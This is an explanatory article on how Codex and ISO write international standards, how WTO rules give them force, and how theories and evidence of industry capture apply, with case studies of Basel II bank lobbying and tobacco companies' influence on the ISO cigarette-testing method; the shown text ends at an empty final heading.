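# Industry capture and unequal participation in international technical standard setting

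## How international standards are written and how voluntary ones come to bind

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, process or test, such as how much lead fruit juice may contain, how wide a freight container should be, or how a laboratory should measure the tar in cigarette smoke. International standards let a factory in one country sell to buyers in many, and they give governments with small technical staffs a text to adopt. Committees write these standards, and many of the people with enough expertise to serve on them work for companies that the standards will affect. Rich countries can also afford to send more experts than poor countries can. Critics have long argued that industry therefore steers the standards. A long list of company delegates shows only that companies were present. It takes more evidence to show that they changed the text, and more still to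 show that they turned the whole standards body away from the public interest.

Much of the evidence comes from two organisations, the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Codex is an intergovernmental food standards body founded in the early 1960s by two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). ISO is a non-governmental federation with one national standards body per country. It covers almost everything else through more than 250 technical committees, and shares a committee on artificial intelligence with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical technology. Neither Codex nor ISO can compel anyone to follow its standards.

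### A food standard's route through Codex

Codex has 189 members (188 countries and the European Union), according to Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are*. The full Commission normally meets once a year and leaves the drafting to committees. Some committees cover subjects that apply to many foods, such as labelling or additives, and others cover a single group of commodities. A worldwide committee has a host country, which appoints the chair and pays the running costs. South Korea, for example, recently took over from the United States as host of the committee on processed fruits and vegetables, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026). The common budget does not cover delegates' travel to committee sessions, so each government sends the delegates it can afford.

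A proposal usually comes from a government or a committee. The proposer writes a project document that sets out the standard's purpose, the scientific advice it will need and a timetable, normally of no more than five years. The Executive Committee, a small group of officers and regional members, reviews the proposal against Codex's priorities. The text then passes through eight steps, which FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023) lays out. The 2026 edition revised the definitions in this part but kept the eight steps.

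At Step 1 the Commission approves the work and chooses a committee to do it. At Step 2 the Codex Secretariat arranges for a first draft. For residues of pesticides or veterinary drugs, the initial figures come from scientific panels that FAO and WHO convene. For milk products and cheeses, under the 2023 manual, the Secretariat circulates recommendations from the International Dairy Federation, a dairy-sector association. Governments and interested international organisations comment at Step 3, and the manual invites them to raise the draft's effect on their economic interests. The committee considers the comments and amends the text at Step 4. At Step 5 the Executive Committee reviews the draft, and the Commission may adopt it as a "draft standard". Steps 6 and 7 repeat the comments and committee debate, and at Step 8 the Commission adopts the text as a Codex standard.

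The Commission may skip Steps 6 and 7, which removes the second round of comment, if a committee recommends it and two-thirds of the votes cast are in favor. The same majority can put an urgent text on an accelerated track that ends at Step 5. The Commission can also send a draft back to any earlier step or hold it at Step 8.

Electronic working groups continue work on the text between sessions. A 2024 FAO handbook for participants describes these groups as a widely used tool, open to members and observer organisations whose representatives may not attend the meetings. The groups lower the cost of taking part, but someone at home still needs the time and expertise to read the drafts and respond to them.

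The Codex Alimentarius Rules of Procedure give each member country one vote. The European Union may vote in place of its member states on matters within its powers, with one vote for each of its voting members present. Each government chooses its own delegation, which consists of one representative and any number of alternates and advisers. The Rules do not bar company employees, and committee members are supposed to send "specialists active in the fields" concerned, many of whom work for food companies. Advisers may speak with the chair's permission, so an industry expert can address a Codex meeting on behalf of a country.

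Observers may speak and submit papers but cannot vote. Codex currently has 246 of them: 59 intergovernmental organisations, 171 non-governmental organisations and 16 UN bodies. The non-governmental group includes both industry federations and consumer associations. Codex Alimentarius' *Information for delegates* advises newcomers that members speak before observers and that speakers usually contribute once on each issue, for a minute or two. According to the same guidance, comments that arrive after the deadline are circulated just before or during the session, usually only in their original language, and may not be fully considered because other delegations have had no time to form a view. On the last day, delegates approve the report of the meeting, typically after having an hour to read the draft. The report usually summarises opinions without naming who expressed them.

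The Codex Alimentarius Commission must make every effort to adopt standards by consensus. If that fails, it may vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides. Contested votes are unusual, but one produced the standard at issue in the best-known trade dispute involving Codex.

### An ISO standard's route to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, and many are private associations. Each national body chooses its status on each committee. A participating member commits to vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. One national body holds the committee's secretariat, which runs the timetable, circulates drafts, prepares the minutes and nominates the chair. The secretariat and the chair must both set aside their national positions.

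In 2026, ISO and IEC combined their procedures in a single edition of their rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, in force since 5 October. The Directives divide the development of a standard into stages, each with its own test (ISO/IEC, 2026).

The committee's participating members vote by correspondence on whether to start work on a proposed standard, normally over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree. At least four of them must also promise to provide experts, or five in a committee with 17 or more participating members. A vote against counts only if the national body explains it.

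The project then goes to a working group of named experts led by a convenor. The committee appoints the convenor for renewable terms of up to three years. Most of the experts come from participating members, but they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. Outside organisations approved for what ISO calls liaison may also nominate experts. The group drafts by consensus. Until this year, a committee could develop a project without a dedicated group. In a circular about the new rules, ISO (2026) ended that arrangement and set a limit of 36 months for a project to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to a year for an international standard.

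At the committee draft stage, members of the committee have at least eight weeks to comment on the text. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and ISO and IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leadership may skip this stage if the working group's experts already agree.

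*Enquiry and final ballots.* All national bodies now vote, whatever their status in the committee, first on an enquiry draft for twelve weeks and then, if the text has changed in substance, on a final draft for six. A draft that passes the enquiry ballot without technical changes goes straight to publication. (ISO's public help page describes observing members as having no vote. That holds for a committee's internal ballots, but not for these.)

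The approval rule is the same in both ballots and has two limbs:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be against.

The count excludes abstentions and any votes against a draft that lack technical comments. A country's vote against a draft therefore counts only if the country gives an engineering or scientific reason.

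Countries that took no part in drafting a standard can decide whether it passes or fails. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Suppose that 24 participating members vote, 16 for and 8 against, and no one else votes. The draft has its two-thirds, but it fails because a third of all votes are negative. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs three-quarters of their votes. If eight national bodies that have not joined the committee also vote in favour, the negative votes fall to 8 out of 32, exactly a quarter, and the same draft passes.

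Participating members must also stay active to keep that status. A member that misses two successive committee meetings and has no expert assigned to the work, or that fails to vote on a formal ballot, gets a reminder. If it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks, it drops to observing status. A standards body with only a handful of staff can therefore remain a participating member of only a limited number of committees.

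Countries normally prepare their votes through a mirror committee, a domestic group that follows the work of the ISO committee on the same subject. It reads the drafts, settles the country's comments, recommends how to vote and nominates experts for the working group. Manufacturers, trade associations, testing laboratories, ministries, universities and consumer groups may all have seats. ISO and IEC make national bodies responsible for taking account of "all relevant interests at their national level", and encourage them to abstain when the country has no agreed view or no expert on the matter. Each country sets its own rules on who gets a seat and whether there is a fee. A company with subsidiaries in ten countries can have staff in the working group as individual experts and also on several of the mirror committees that instruct national votes. A consumer organisation has the same formal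 rights, and can take part through a mirror committee or, internationally, through the federation Consumers International, which ISO names as a channel for consumers' views.

### How a voluntary text gains force

All standards produced by these procedures are voluntary. According to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*, Codex texts become enforceable only through national legislation or regulation, and an ISO standard is initially a document for sale. The simplest way to make a standard binding is for a parliament or ministry to copy its wording into law or regulation, or cite it there by number. Some countries also apply Codex limits by default where they have set none of their own.

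Purchasing contracts can make voluntary standards binding in practice without legislation. When a supermarket chain or a car maker requires its suppliers to be certified to an ISO management standard, a supplier that wants the business has to get certified. Public buyers do something similar on a larger scale. Governments that have joined the WTO's procurement agreement undertake to base their technical specifications on international standards, where appropriate and where such standards exist.

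The largest change came in 1995, when two agreements of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) made international standards a benchmark for national rules. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers protection against pests and diseases, and against additives, contaminants and toxins in food. It names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. Members must base their measures on those standards where they exist, and a measure that conforms to them is presumed lawful. A government may choose a higher level of protection if it has scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment.

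The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers most other product rules, including a good deal of food labelling. Governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A regulation that pursues such an aim and accords with the standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), both members of the WTO's staff, point out in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that this obligation leaves governments some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it, and that this combination has caused friction in committee work, negotiations and litigation.

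Before 1995 a government could treat a Codex standard as a minimum and set rules as strict as it liked. Critics of the SPS Agreement argued that it had turned the standards into a maximum, because an exporting country could now bring a complaint against any country with stricter rules. The first big test was the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had adopted standards for five of the six hormones at issue and considered them safe when used according to good practice. The United States and Canada complained, and in 1997 a WTO panel interpreted the duty to "base" measures on international standards as a duty to conform to them, an interpretation under which the critics were almost right.

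The WTO's Appellate Body overturned the panel's reading in 1998. It held that a rule can be based on a standard without conforming to it, and that the panel's reading would have made Codex standards binding even though Codex issues them as recommendations. It also held that choosing a higher level of protection is a government's right, not an exception it must plead for. Europe still lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment, and its opponents later won permission to impose retaliatory tariffs.

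European law reserved the name "sardines" for one species of preserved fish, whereas a Codex standard let sellers use it for other species if they added a qualifying word, such as the country of origin. Peru, which sold one of those other species, challenged the European rule at the WTO and won in 2002. The Appellate Body ruled that Peru had to show that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate for Europe's aims, and found that Peru had done so.

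Calling a Codex standard a "ceiling" therefore overstates its legal force. A country may set a stricter rule, but it needs scientific evidence that will survive a challenge. Few would challenge a rule that matches the standard or is laxer, since trade law mainly gives exporters a reason to attack strict rules. The wording of a Codex limit thus determines who has to pay for the science, which gives food companies and exporting countries reason to care about it. Consumers International's *Healthy Diets* says that the standards matter, despite not being legally binding, because of their role in WTO disputes.

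The European Union gives standards legal effects that directly affect companies. For many products, EU law sets only broad essential requirements, such as that a machine must be safe. The European Commission then asks one of the three European standards organisations to write a harmonised standard that supplies the detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may take another route, but must then produce its own evidence that the product complies, and for some products must pay an outside assessor to check. Most manufacturers follow the standard instead. The EU's highest court has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016, although they remain voluntary.

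ISO standards can enter this system too. Under a 1991 agreement, CEN, the main European standards organisation, can adopt an ISO standard as a European one. Its members must then publish it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, was adopted this way and now supports a presumption of conformity with EU law. A dozen experts settling a sentence in an ISO working group can therefore end up deciding what a manufacturer must do to sell in 27 countries.

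### The WTO's six principles

The TBT Agreement gives this weight to "international standards" without listing the bodies that can produce them. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement tried to fill this gap with six principles. The principles appear in an annex to the committee's decisions and recommendations (WTO 2014), not in the treaty itself.

*Transparency* requires a standards body to make its work programme, drafts and results accessible and to allow time for written comment. *Openness* means that the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join and take part at every stage without discrimination. *Impartiality and consensus* call for a process that does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. *Effectiveness and relevance* mean that standards should meet regulatory and market needs without distorting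 competition or holding back innovation. *Coherence* means that standards bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work. Under the *development dimension*, they should take account of the constraints that keep developing countries from participating effectively and look for tangible ways to ease them.

American standards organisations, several of which admit companies and individuals directly and have no national delegations, read the decision as allowing their standards to count as international. Weiss (2016), writing on the website of one of them, ASTM, argued that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, not the name of the body that issued it. ASTM has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the text of the decision supports it. ISO and IEC state at the front of their Directives that their procedures exist to safeguard the six principles.

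The principles acquired some legal force in 2012, when the Appellate Body used them in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It held that the standard at issue was not international because the body behind it admitted new countries only by invitation and so was not open to all WTO members. That test concerns countries' access. The principles' ban on favouring "particular suppliers" comes closer to a rule against capture, but they do not limit the share of seats that companies may hold or reserve any for consumers or workers. On the development dimension, they do not specify how much money is required or who must provide it.

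## What capture means and what would prove it

Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture to explain how national regulators behave, and most of the theory is still about such regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state can compel people, and Stigler listed four favours an industry might want from it: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and help with fixing prices. Barriers are often worth more to an industry than subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that claim a share.

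Stigler's example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. If the railways had shaped the limits, the limits should have been strictest where rail hauls were short, since trucks competed best over short distances. Stigler also expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The limits fitted all three predictions. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, a distinction with no obvious basis in engineering.

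Stigler's article on economic regulation never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers took up his idea under that name. Many also adopted his method of inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule benefits someone, so a search for winners is bound to succeed. This mistake is especially easy to make with technical standards. When a committee chooses a standard plug, the firms that already make that plug gain, whether they lobbied for it or the committee simply chose the most common design.

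### A three-part test

Carpenter and Moss use the word "capture" only when an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture.

Anyone who alleges capture must first define the public interest clearly enough that someone else could show the definition to be wrong. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests legislation as one place to find such a definition. Codex's mandate to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade provides a similar benchmark. A European harmonised standard can be judged against the essential requirements of the law it supports. The ISO standard for the width of a freight container has no comparable benchmark, so a critic would have to propose and defend one.

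The critic must then show that the policy moved away from the benchmark and towards what the industry wanted. For a standard, this usually means comparing successive drafts, or comparing the final text with the figure a scientific panel recommended.

Finally, the industry must have intended the shift, acted to bring it about, and been effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Critics often leave this out. Historians have long quoted an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because such bodies come to see things the railroads' way as they get older. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was a prediction, and that the letter is not evidence that it came true. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the American airline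 business, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think the board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their test, but even there they find proof of the airlines' own action and intent elusive.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test may miss some real cases. Companies seldom write down that they intend to work against the public. The test is better suited to judging an accusation of capture than to justifying a precaution against it. A standards body that wants to cap the number of company seats need only show a risk, just as a court doesn't need proof of bias to excuse a juror who knows the defendant.

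Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. Stigler mostly had in mind industries that wanted more regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules they have to obey. Both can happen in a standards committee. A test that requires a very expensive laboratory shuts out small manufacturers, and a lenient limit saves every manufacturer money.

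### Conditions that resemble capture

As Heims (2023) complains in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, writers on regulation often mistake possible causes of capture, such as staff moving between a regulator and the industry, for capture itself. In standard setting, the usual mistake is to treat the presence of company employees as capture, but those employees may disagree with one another, or the other delegates may not give in to them.

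Relying on a company's expertise is not capture either, if the expertise is sound. A committee may need to know how fast an additive breaks down in storage and have no source other than the manufacturer. Using the manufacturer's figure does the public no harm if it is right, but the danger is that nobody else can check it.

Information overload can also favour industry without anyone planning it. A committee may receive more technical comments than its members have time to read, which helps the organisations with the most staff. Overload is a method of capture only if a company sends the material to bury objections.

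In Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak uses "cultural capture" to describe regulators absorbing the assumptions and vocabulary of the people they regulate, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it. Engineers on a standards committee have often taken the same degrees and worked for the same few employers, so they may think alike even if no company arranged it. This could harm consumers as much as deliberate capture. A declaration of financial interests would not reveal this shared thinking, but recruiting members with different training might help.

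Domination by powerful states is the hardest of these to tell apart from capture, because governments often speak for their largest companies. A ministry may defend a national manufacturer to protect jobs, or because the manufacturer has won it over. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, tried to separate these motives using leaked records from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on how much capital banks must hold against losses. A national regulator's probability of opposing a proposal rose by 30% if the country's biggest banks opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where they jointly held more of the domestic market, and the link was strongest for regulators who had previously worked in large banks. These findings fit capture better than national interest, though Haselmann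 and colleagues concede they cannot clearly rule out other explanations.

### The missing legal limits above the state

National regulators work under laws that make capture harder, even if those laws often fail. American agencies, for example, must normally publish proposed rules and take comments, and courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. A 1972 statute also requires the agencies' advisory committees to have a balanced membership. Berman (2017), in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, argues that standard setting has moved to the international level, where such constraints are missing. International bodies turned to industry because products had become too complex for regulators to keep up with, and most did so without building a comparable system to manage the risk of capture.

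Berman describes "information capture", in which regulators depend on what industry tells them, and "representational capture", in which they hear mainly from industry. By Carpenter and Moss's test, these conditions make capture more likely, but a critic would still have to show that regulation shifted away from the public interest toward industry's interests, and that industry intended the shift.

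Berman's most detailed example is the International Conference on Harmonization (ICH), in which drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan wrote testing standards together with the trade associations of companies that make patented drugs. The standards were designed for new medicines, but regulators also applied them to generic copies, which raised costs for a poorer industry that had no part in writing them. Non-commercial developers of drugs for neglected tropical diseases also had to follow the standards, and Berman links this to a decline in such work. The harm is clear enough, but the example lacks evidence of intent, and Berman allows that the harm to developing countries may have been unintentional.

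The other health examples vary in strength. Tobacco companies' own documents show that they worked to undermine tobacco control at the World Health Organization. An alliance of food and drink companies, including Coca-Cola and Nestlé, tried to influence WHO recommendations on sugar, but this does not show that they succeeded. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, critics accused WHO of recommending vaccine purchases under the influence of drug companies. Firms that stood to gain had funded key scientists involved in the planning, and WHO had not published the conflict of interest. That was a serious failing, but it does not prove that the scientists would otherwise have given different advice. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO for this. According to *Horizontal Review between International Organizations* (Deshman, 2011), such review of one international organisation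 by another appears to be rare, which supports Berman's point about weak oversight.

The political scientist Kevin Young, however, argues in *Policy takers or policy makers* that industry groups face extra difficulties when they lobby international regulators, whose decisions tend to be more opaque and who are harder to hold to account for unpopular ones. Berman recommends more transparency as a safeguard, but secrecy can hinder lobbyists as well as exclude the public.

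### The case for company experts

Companies have a strong claim to a place on standards committees. Their engineers know how a product fails, what a test costs and how much variation a factory can avoid. A committee without that knowledge may specify a test that gives different results in different laboratories, or a limit too low for any instrument to measure. If the standard is voluntary, manufacturers will ignore it or write a rival standard in a forum where consumers have no seat. If a government has made it compulsory, both buyers and sellers will pay for the mistake.

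Companies also do much of the work at their own expense. They release staff for years of drafting and pay for their travel, and neither ISO nor Codex could afford to replace these contributions. Companies also have some reason to be honest, because they will have to apply the standard themselves, and competitors on the committee will object if one of them tries to write its own patented process into the text. A company that expects the committee to ignore its concerns has little reason to share what it knows.

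This defence works best for questions of fact, such as whether a test is repeatable. It is much weaker on how much risk consumers should bear, where a manufacturer's chemist has no special authority. Competition also does not protect the public when a weaker limit would save every company on the committee money. Committees cannot easily separate questions of fact from questions of risk, because a single number in a draft may settle both what is measurable and what is acceptable. The need for expertise justifies giving companies seats and a proper hearing, but it is a weaker reason to give them most of the seats or the final decision.

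### Bank lobbying at the Basel Committee

Banking is a hard case for theories of capture. Banks are rich and expert, and a small change in capital rules can be worth billions to them. The Basel Committee set out to replace its first capital accord in 1998 and published the successor, Basel II, in 2004. In *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Young (2010) studied the lobbying campaigns of those years, internationally and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Young traced the campaigns through primary documents and used statistics and systematic comparison to look for conditions associated with success. For *Transnational regulatory capture*, Young (2012) drew on archives and interviews with people who helped make the accord.

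Lobbyists had unprecedented access to policymaking, but this did not always give them influence. When they had influence, the rules sometimes became stricter. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a lobbying campaign succeeded, but no single condition was enough to ensure success.

One proposal that survived lobbying was a requirement for banks to hold capital against operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud, human error or failed systems. *Regulators talk tough in Basel's CP3*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that the Basel Committee was keeping the charge despite serious lobbying by American and European banks for a softer approach. The final accord included the charge but let banks with approved systems calculate it with their own models.

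Lall (2011), in *From failure to failure*, treats the same accord, Basel II, as a clear case of capture by large international banks. Lall judges it against the committee's stated aim of at least maintaining the overall level of capital in the banking system. Basel II let banks with the necessary resources estimate credit risk with internal models, and an official study found that minimum capital requirements for banks using the advanced version would fall by 15.5% on average. A later study estimated a 1.7% increase for banks on the standard method, which were mostly smaller. Lall argues that the outcome favoured those who reached the decision-makers first, and rejects the idea that the United States simply got its way, since Congress criticised American regulators for putting the country's regional banks at a disadvantage.

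Both accounts can be partly right, because banks could lose many campaigns and still win the concession worth most to them. Young's findings show that heavy lobbying is not proof of capture. They are less reassuring about ISO because company employees sit in its working groups and draft the text, while banks had to lobby the Basel Committee from outside.

### A ladder of evidence

A group can get the outcome it wanted without having caused it. *When Does Finance Win* (Commain, 2022), a study of the capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, therefore recognises influence only where a proposal changed, the change went in the direction a group wanted, and the group's lobbying caused it. The table combines these conditions with Carpenter and Moss's requirements and roughly ranks the evidence for claims about standards bodies, with the weakest at the top.

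| Evidence | What it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance counts, such as the number of company employees at Codex meetings | Presence | The companies changed nothing |
| Records of who ran the secretariat, wrote the draft or funded the research | An opportunity for influence | They did the job impartially |
| A final text that matches a company's request | The company got what it wanted | Others wanted the same, or the science pointed that way |
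| Drafts, comments and minutes that trace a change of text to the company | Influence | The change improved the standard |
| Repeated changes of this kind, away from a stated public-interest benchmark | Harmful influence | The company made an honest mistake |
| All of this, plus internal documents showing that the company intended the shift | Capture | The public is still better off with the standard than without it |

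A company's internal documents can prove that it tried to influence a standard, but proving that it succeeded also requires tracing a change in the text to its efforts. Internal documents and records of how a text changed are both hard to find, since Codex meeting reports usually omit who said what and ISO working groups keep their papers private. The tobacco industry is the main exception, because American lawsuits forced its companies to release their internal files.

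## Tobacco companies and the ISO test for cigarettes

The tobacco files include letters, minutes and strategy papers about ISO Technical Committee 126, which covers tobacco and tobacco products. The committee writes the methods that laboratories use to measure the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke. European law limits all three substances and names the ISO methods for checking them, so a method that gives low readings lets stronger cigarettes onto the market.

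### How the smoking machine works

The machine lights a cigarette and draws on it at fixed intervals until it burns down to a marked point. A pad traps the particles in the smoke. Tar is the weight of those particles minus water and nicotine. ISO 3308 specifies how the machine puffs.

Many filters have rings of tiny holes. When the machine puffs, it pulls in air through the holes, and the air dilutes the smoke. The holes stay open on the machine, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover many of them. Smokers also tend to puff harder or more often on a weak cigarette to get the nicotine they are used to, which researchers call compensation.

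In 2018 ISO published a second, "intense" regime, ISO 20778, which uses larger and more frequent puffs and blocks the filter's ventilation holes. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* used both regimes and lists the settings in the first four rows below. The other rows show the calculated amount of smoke each regime draws through the tobacco.

| | ISO 3308 | ISO 20778 (intense) |
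|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 mL | 55 mL |
| Puff duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One puff every | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes | Open | Fully blocked |
| Total drawn per minute | 35 mL | 110 mL |
| Smoke per minute, filter without holes | 35 mL | 110 mL |
| Smoke per minute, filter whose holes supply 80% of each puff | 7 mL | 110 mL |

The intense regime draws about three times as much smoke per minute through a filter without holes and nearly 16 times as much through the heavily ventilated filter, because blocking the holes multiplies the ratio by five. The ratio for tar per cigarette will not be exactly the same, since harder puffing burns the cigarette down sooner and changes how much the filter retains.

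Real cigarettes show gaps of this size. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 brands with the Canadian Intense method, which has the same puffing regime as ISO 20778. Every brand gave at least twice the level its manufacturer had declared, and some gave more than 20 times as much. The gap was widest for brands with low ISO readings, which were mainly due to ventilation. Marlboro Prime had the largest gap, with 26 times the tar and 17 times the nicotine on its label, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018). RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports that when the institute later tested all filter cigarettes on the Dutch market with a similar method, every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide. These results do not mean that the manufacturers broke the law, because the limits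 apply to readings from the ISO 3308 machine.

RIVM considers the intense method a better approximation of what smokers inhale, but some tobacco-control researchers disagree. In *Revising the machine smoking regime for cigarette emissions*, Hammond, Wiebel, Kozlowski and colleagues (2007) reviewed the alternatives to the ISO regime using data on 238 Canadian brands. They concluded that none represented smokers or predicted their exposure better than the ISO regime. The intense method's puff volume is realistic for some people. A small study of Canadian smokers recorded an average puff of 52 mL for three popular brands with little ventilation. But smokers adapt their puffing to the cigarette, while the machine uses the same setting for every brand. Hammond and colleagues advised regulators to remove the emission figures from cigarette packs and to settle these problems before using any regime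 to set limits.

### Who wrote the method

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency, specified the first official standard for testing cigarettes by machine in 1966. ISO set up Technical Committee 126 in 1968. A year later, the Cooperation Centre for Scientific Research Relative to Tobacco (CORESTA), a research body dominated by tobacco companies and state tobacco monopolies, published a method similar to the FTC's. Countries used slightly different methods until 1991, when ISO adopted a common one. CORESTA's *Review of Smoking Methods* (1991) says that ISO asked it to consider establishing a single reference method, and that its task force was to pass the resulting methods to ISO.

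Stella Bialous and Derek Yach searched the industry's files for evidence of how this arrangement worked and published the results in *Tobacco Control* in 2001. They found that Technical Committee 126 almost always referred proposals that needed study to CORESTA. CORESTA did the science, ran the comparisons between laboratories and recommended a method, which the committee then turned into a standard. In 1997, for example, CORESTA minutes recorded that a draft standard for measuring nicotine in indoor air, which was technically the same as CORESTA's own method, would be published with only editorial changes.

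Fifty-two people attended the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa. Only seven identified themselves as representing their national standards body, and two more came from DIN, the German standards body, which ran the secretariat. When Bialous and Yach wrote, the committee's chairman was someone who had worked for Imperial Tobacco, had headed CORESTA's technology group and was known as the inventor of a type of ventilated filter.

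The share of members from industry is disputed. A Philip Morris researcher put it at about 80% in 1993. Richard Baker, a senior scientist at British American Tobacco (BAT), replied that tobacco companies made up only 44%. Shatenstein writes in *Smoke in the machine* that almost all the rest came from the companies' partners and suppliers. Shatenstein was an editor at Tobacco Control and so had a stake in the dispute, but the two figures are compatible if the higher one includes suppliers.

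These numbers show that the companies were present, and the drafting arrangement gave them an exceptional opportunity for influence. Outsiders could still intervene, however. Shortly before a 1996 meeting of the ISO committee, the British standards body submitted proposals on the smoking methods, and CORESTA complained in its minutes that government laboratories were eager to have their say, with ISO's support. CORESTA decided to delay its own revised methods until it had seen ISO's amendments, so that the two sets would stay close. For hand-rolled cigarettes, it planned to settle the method before inviting government laboratories to help validate it.

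### What the companies said they wanted

The Philip Morris researcher who estimated the committee's membership also recommended that the company do all the technical work in CORESTA "and then have it endorsed by ISO". The company's plan for 1983 to 1988 had already included the aim of directing ISO's activities "in the PM sense". According to a 1990 company document, working internationally was attractive because local authorities lacked technical experts and exposed the company to anti-smoking groups, whereas governments often accepted a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation.

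The most damaging document is a 1993 memo by Manuel Bourlas, a Philip Morris manager. The European Community had decided to limit tar to 15 mg per cigarette, which Philip Morris had foreseen by 1988. Bourlas wrote that the company's strategy centred on the differences between national test methods, which it seemed prudent to harmonise. A team covering 23 markets worked on harmonisation for three years. The new ISO method lowered readings by about 1 mg for a cigarette near 16 mg. Marlboro's reading fell from about 15.5 mg, just over the limit, to about 14.5 mg, and Bourlas added that the company had not changed the product.

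A dispute over BAT's Barclay cigarette also shows that companies knew the machine measured less tar from ventilated cigarettes than smokers inhaled. Barclay, an "ultra-light" cigarette sold in the early 1980s, had four air channels along the outside of its filter. The machine measured 1 mg of tar with the channels open and 5 mg with them blocked, and a smoker's lips would partly block them. Philip Morris objected that the standard test did not suit this filter. BAT answered that smokers got more tar from every ventilated cigarette than the machine measured, and that Barclay differed only in degree.

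The companies pursued the dispute at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for channel filters, that measurements of ordinary ventilated cigarettes would not change, and that Philip Morris would drop its lawsuits. Competition had exposed the flaw in the test only where the flaw gave one company an advantage over another. Neither company wanted to correct the readings for the ventilated cigarettes they both sold.

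### The industry's reply

Baker's answer to Bialous and Yach first appeared in 2002, in a journal that the German cigarette manufacturers' association sponsored. In it, Baker thanked 20 colleagues at rival companies and elsewhere, so it is close to a statement by the whole industry.

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, argues that the method was meant only to compare cigarettes smoked under identical conditions. The way people smoke varies from person to person and from one cigarette to the next, so no machine could predict what a smoker takes in. The FTC stated this purpose in 1967, and scientists inside and outside the industry repeated it for decades. Public health scientists had themselves called for lower-tar cigarettes since the 1950s, and some health authorities had used machine readings to set limits. Baker also maintains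 that smokers who switch to low-tar brands compensate only partly and so take in less.

Baker says that small national differences in equipment and procedure had made tar readings differ by about 10%, and that harmonisation in the 1991 method removed these differences after extensive comparison between laboratories. The change in Bourlas's memo, 1 mg in 16 or about 6%, is consistent with this. A common method was a reasonable goal for any standards body, and Philip Morris pursued it too, in order to bring Marlboro under a legal limit.

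The argument about comparison is partly right, and Bialous and Yach accepted that the method can rank cigarettes by what a machine draws from them. But a ranking is useful to smokers only if the error is similar for every brand, and in the Dutch tests it ranged from a factor of two to more than 20. Suppose the ISO machine measures 10 mg from one brand and 1 mg from another. If the true figure is twice the reading for the first and 20 times for the second, both deliver 20 mg. Companies nevertheless sold cigarettes with low readings under names such as "light" and "mild".

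### Applying the capture test

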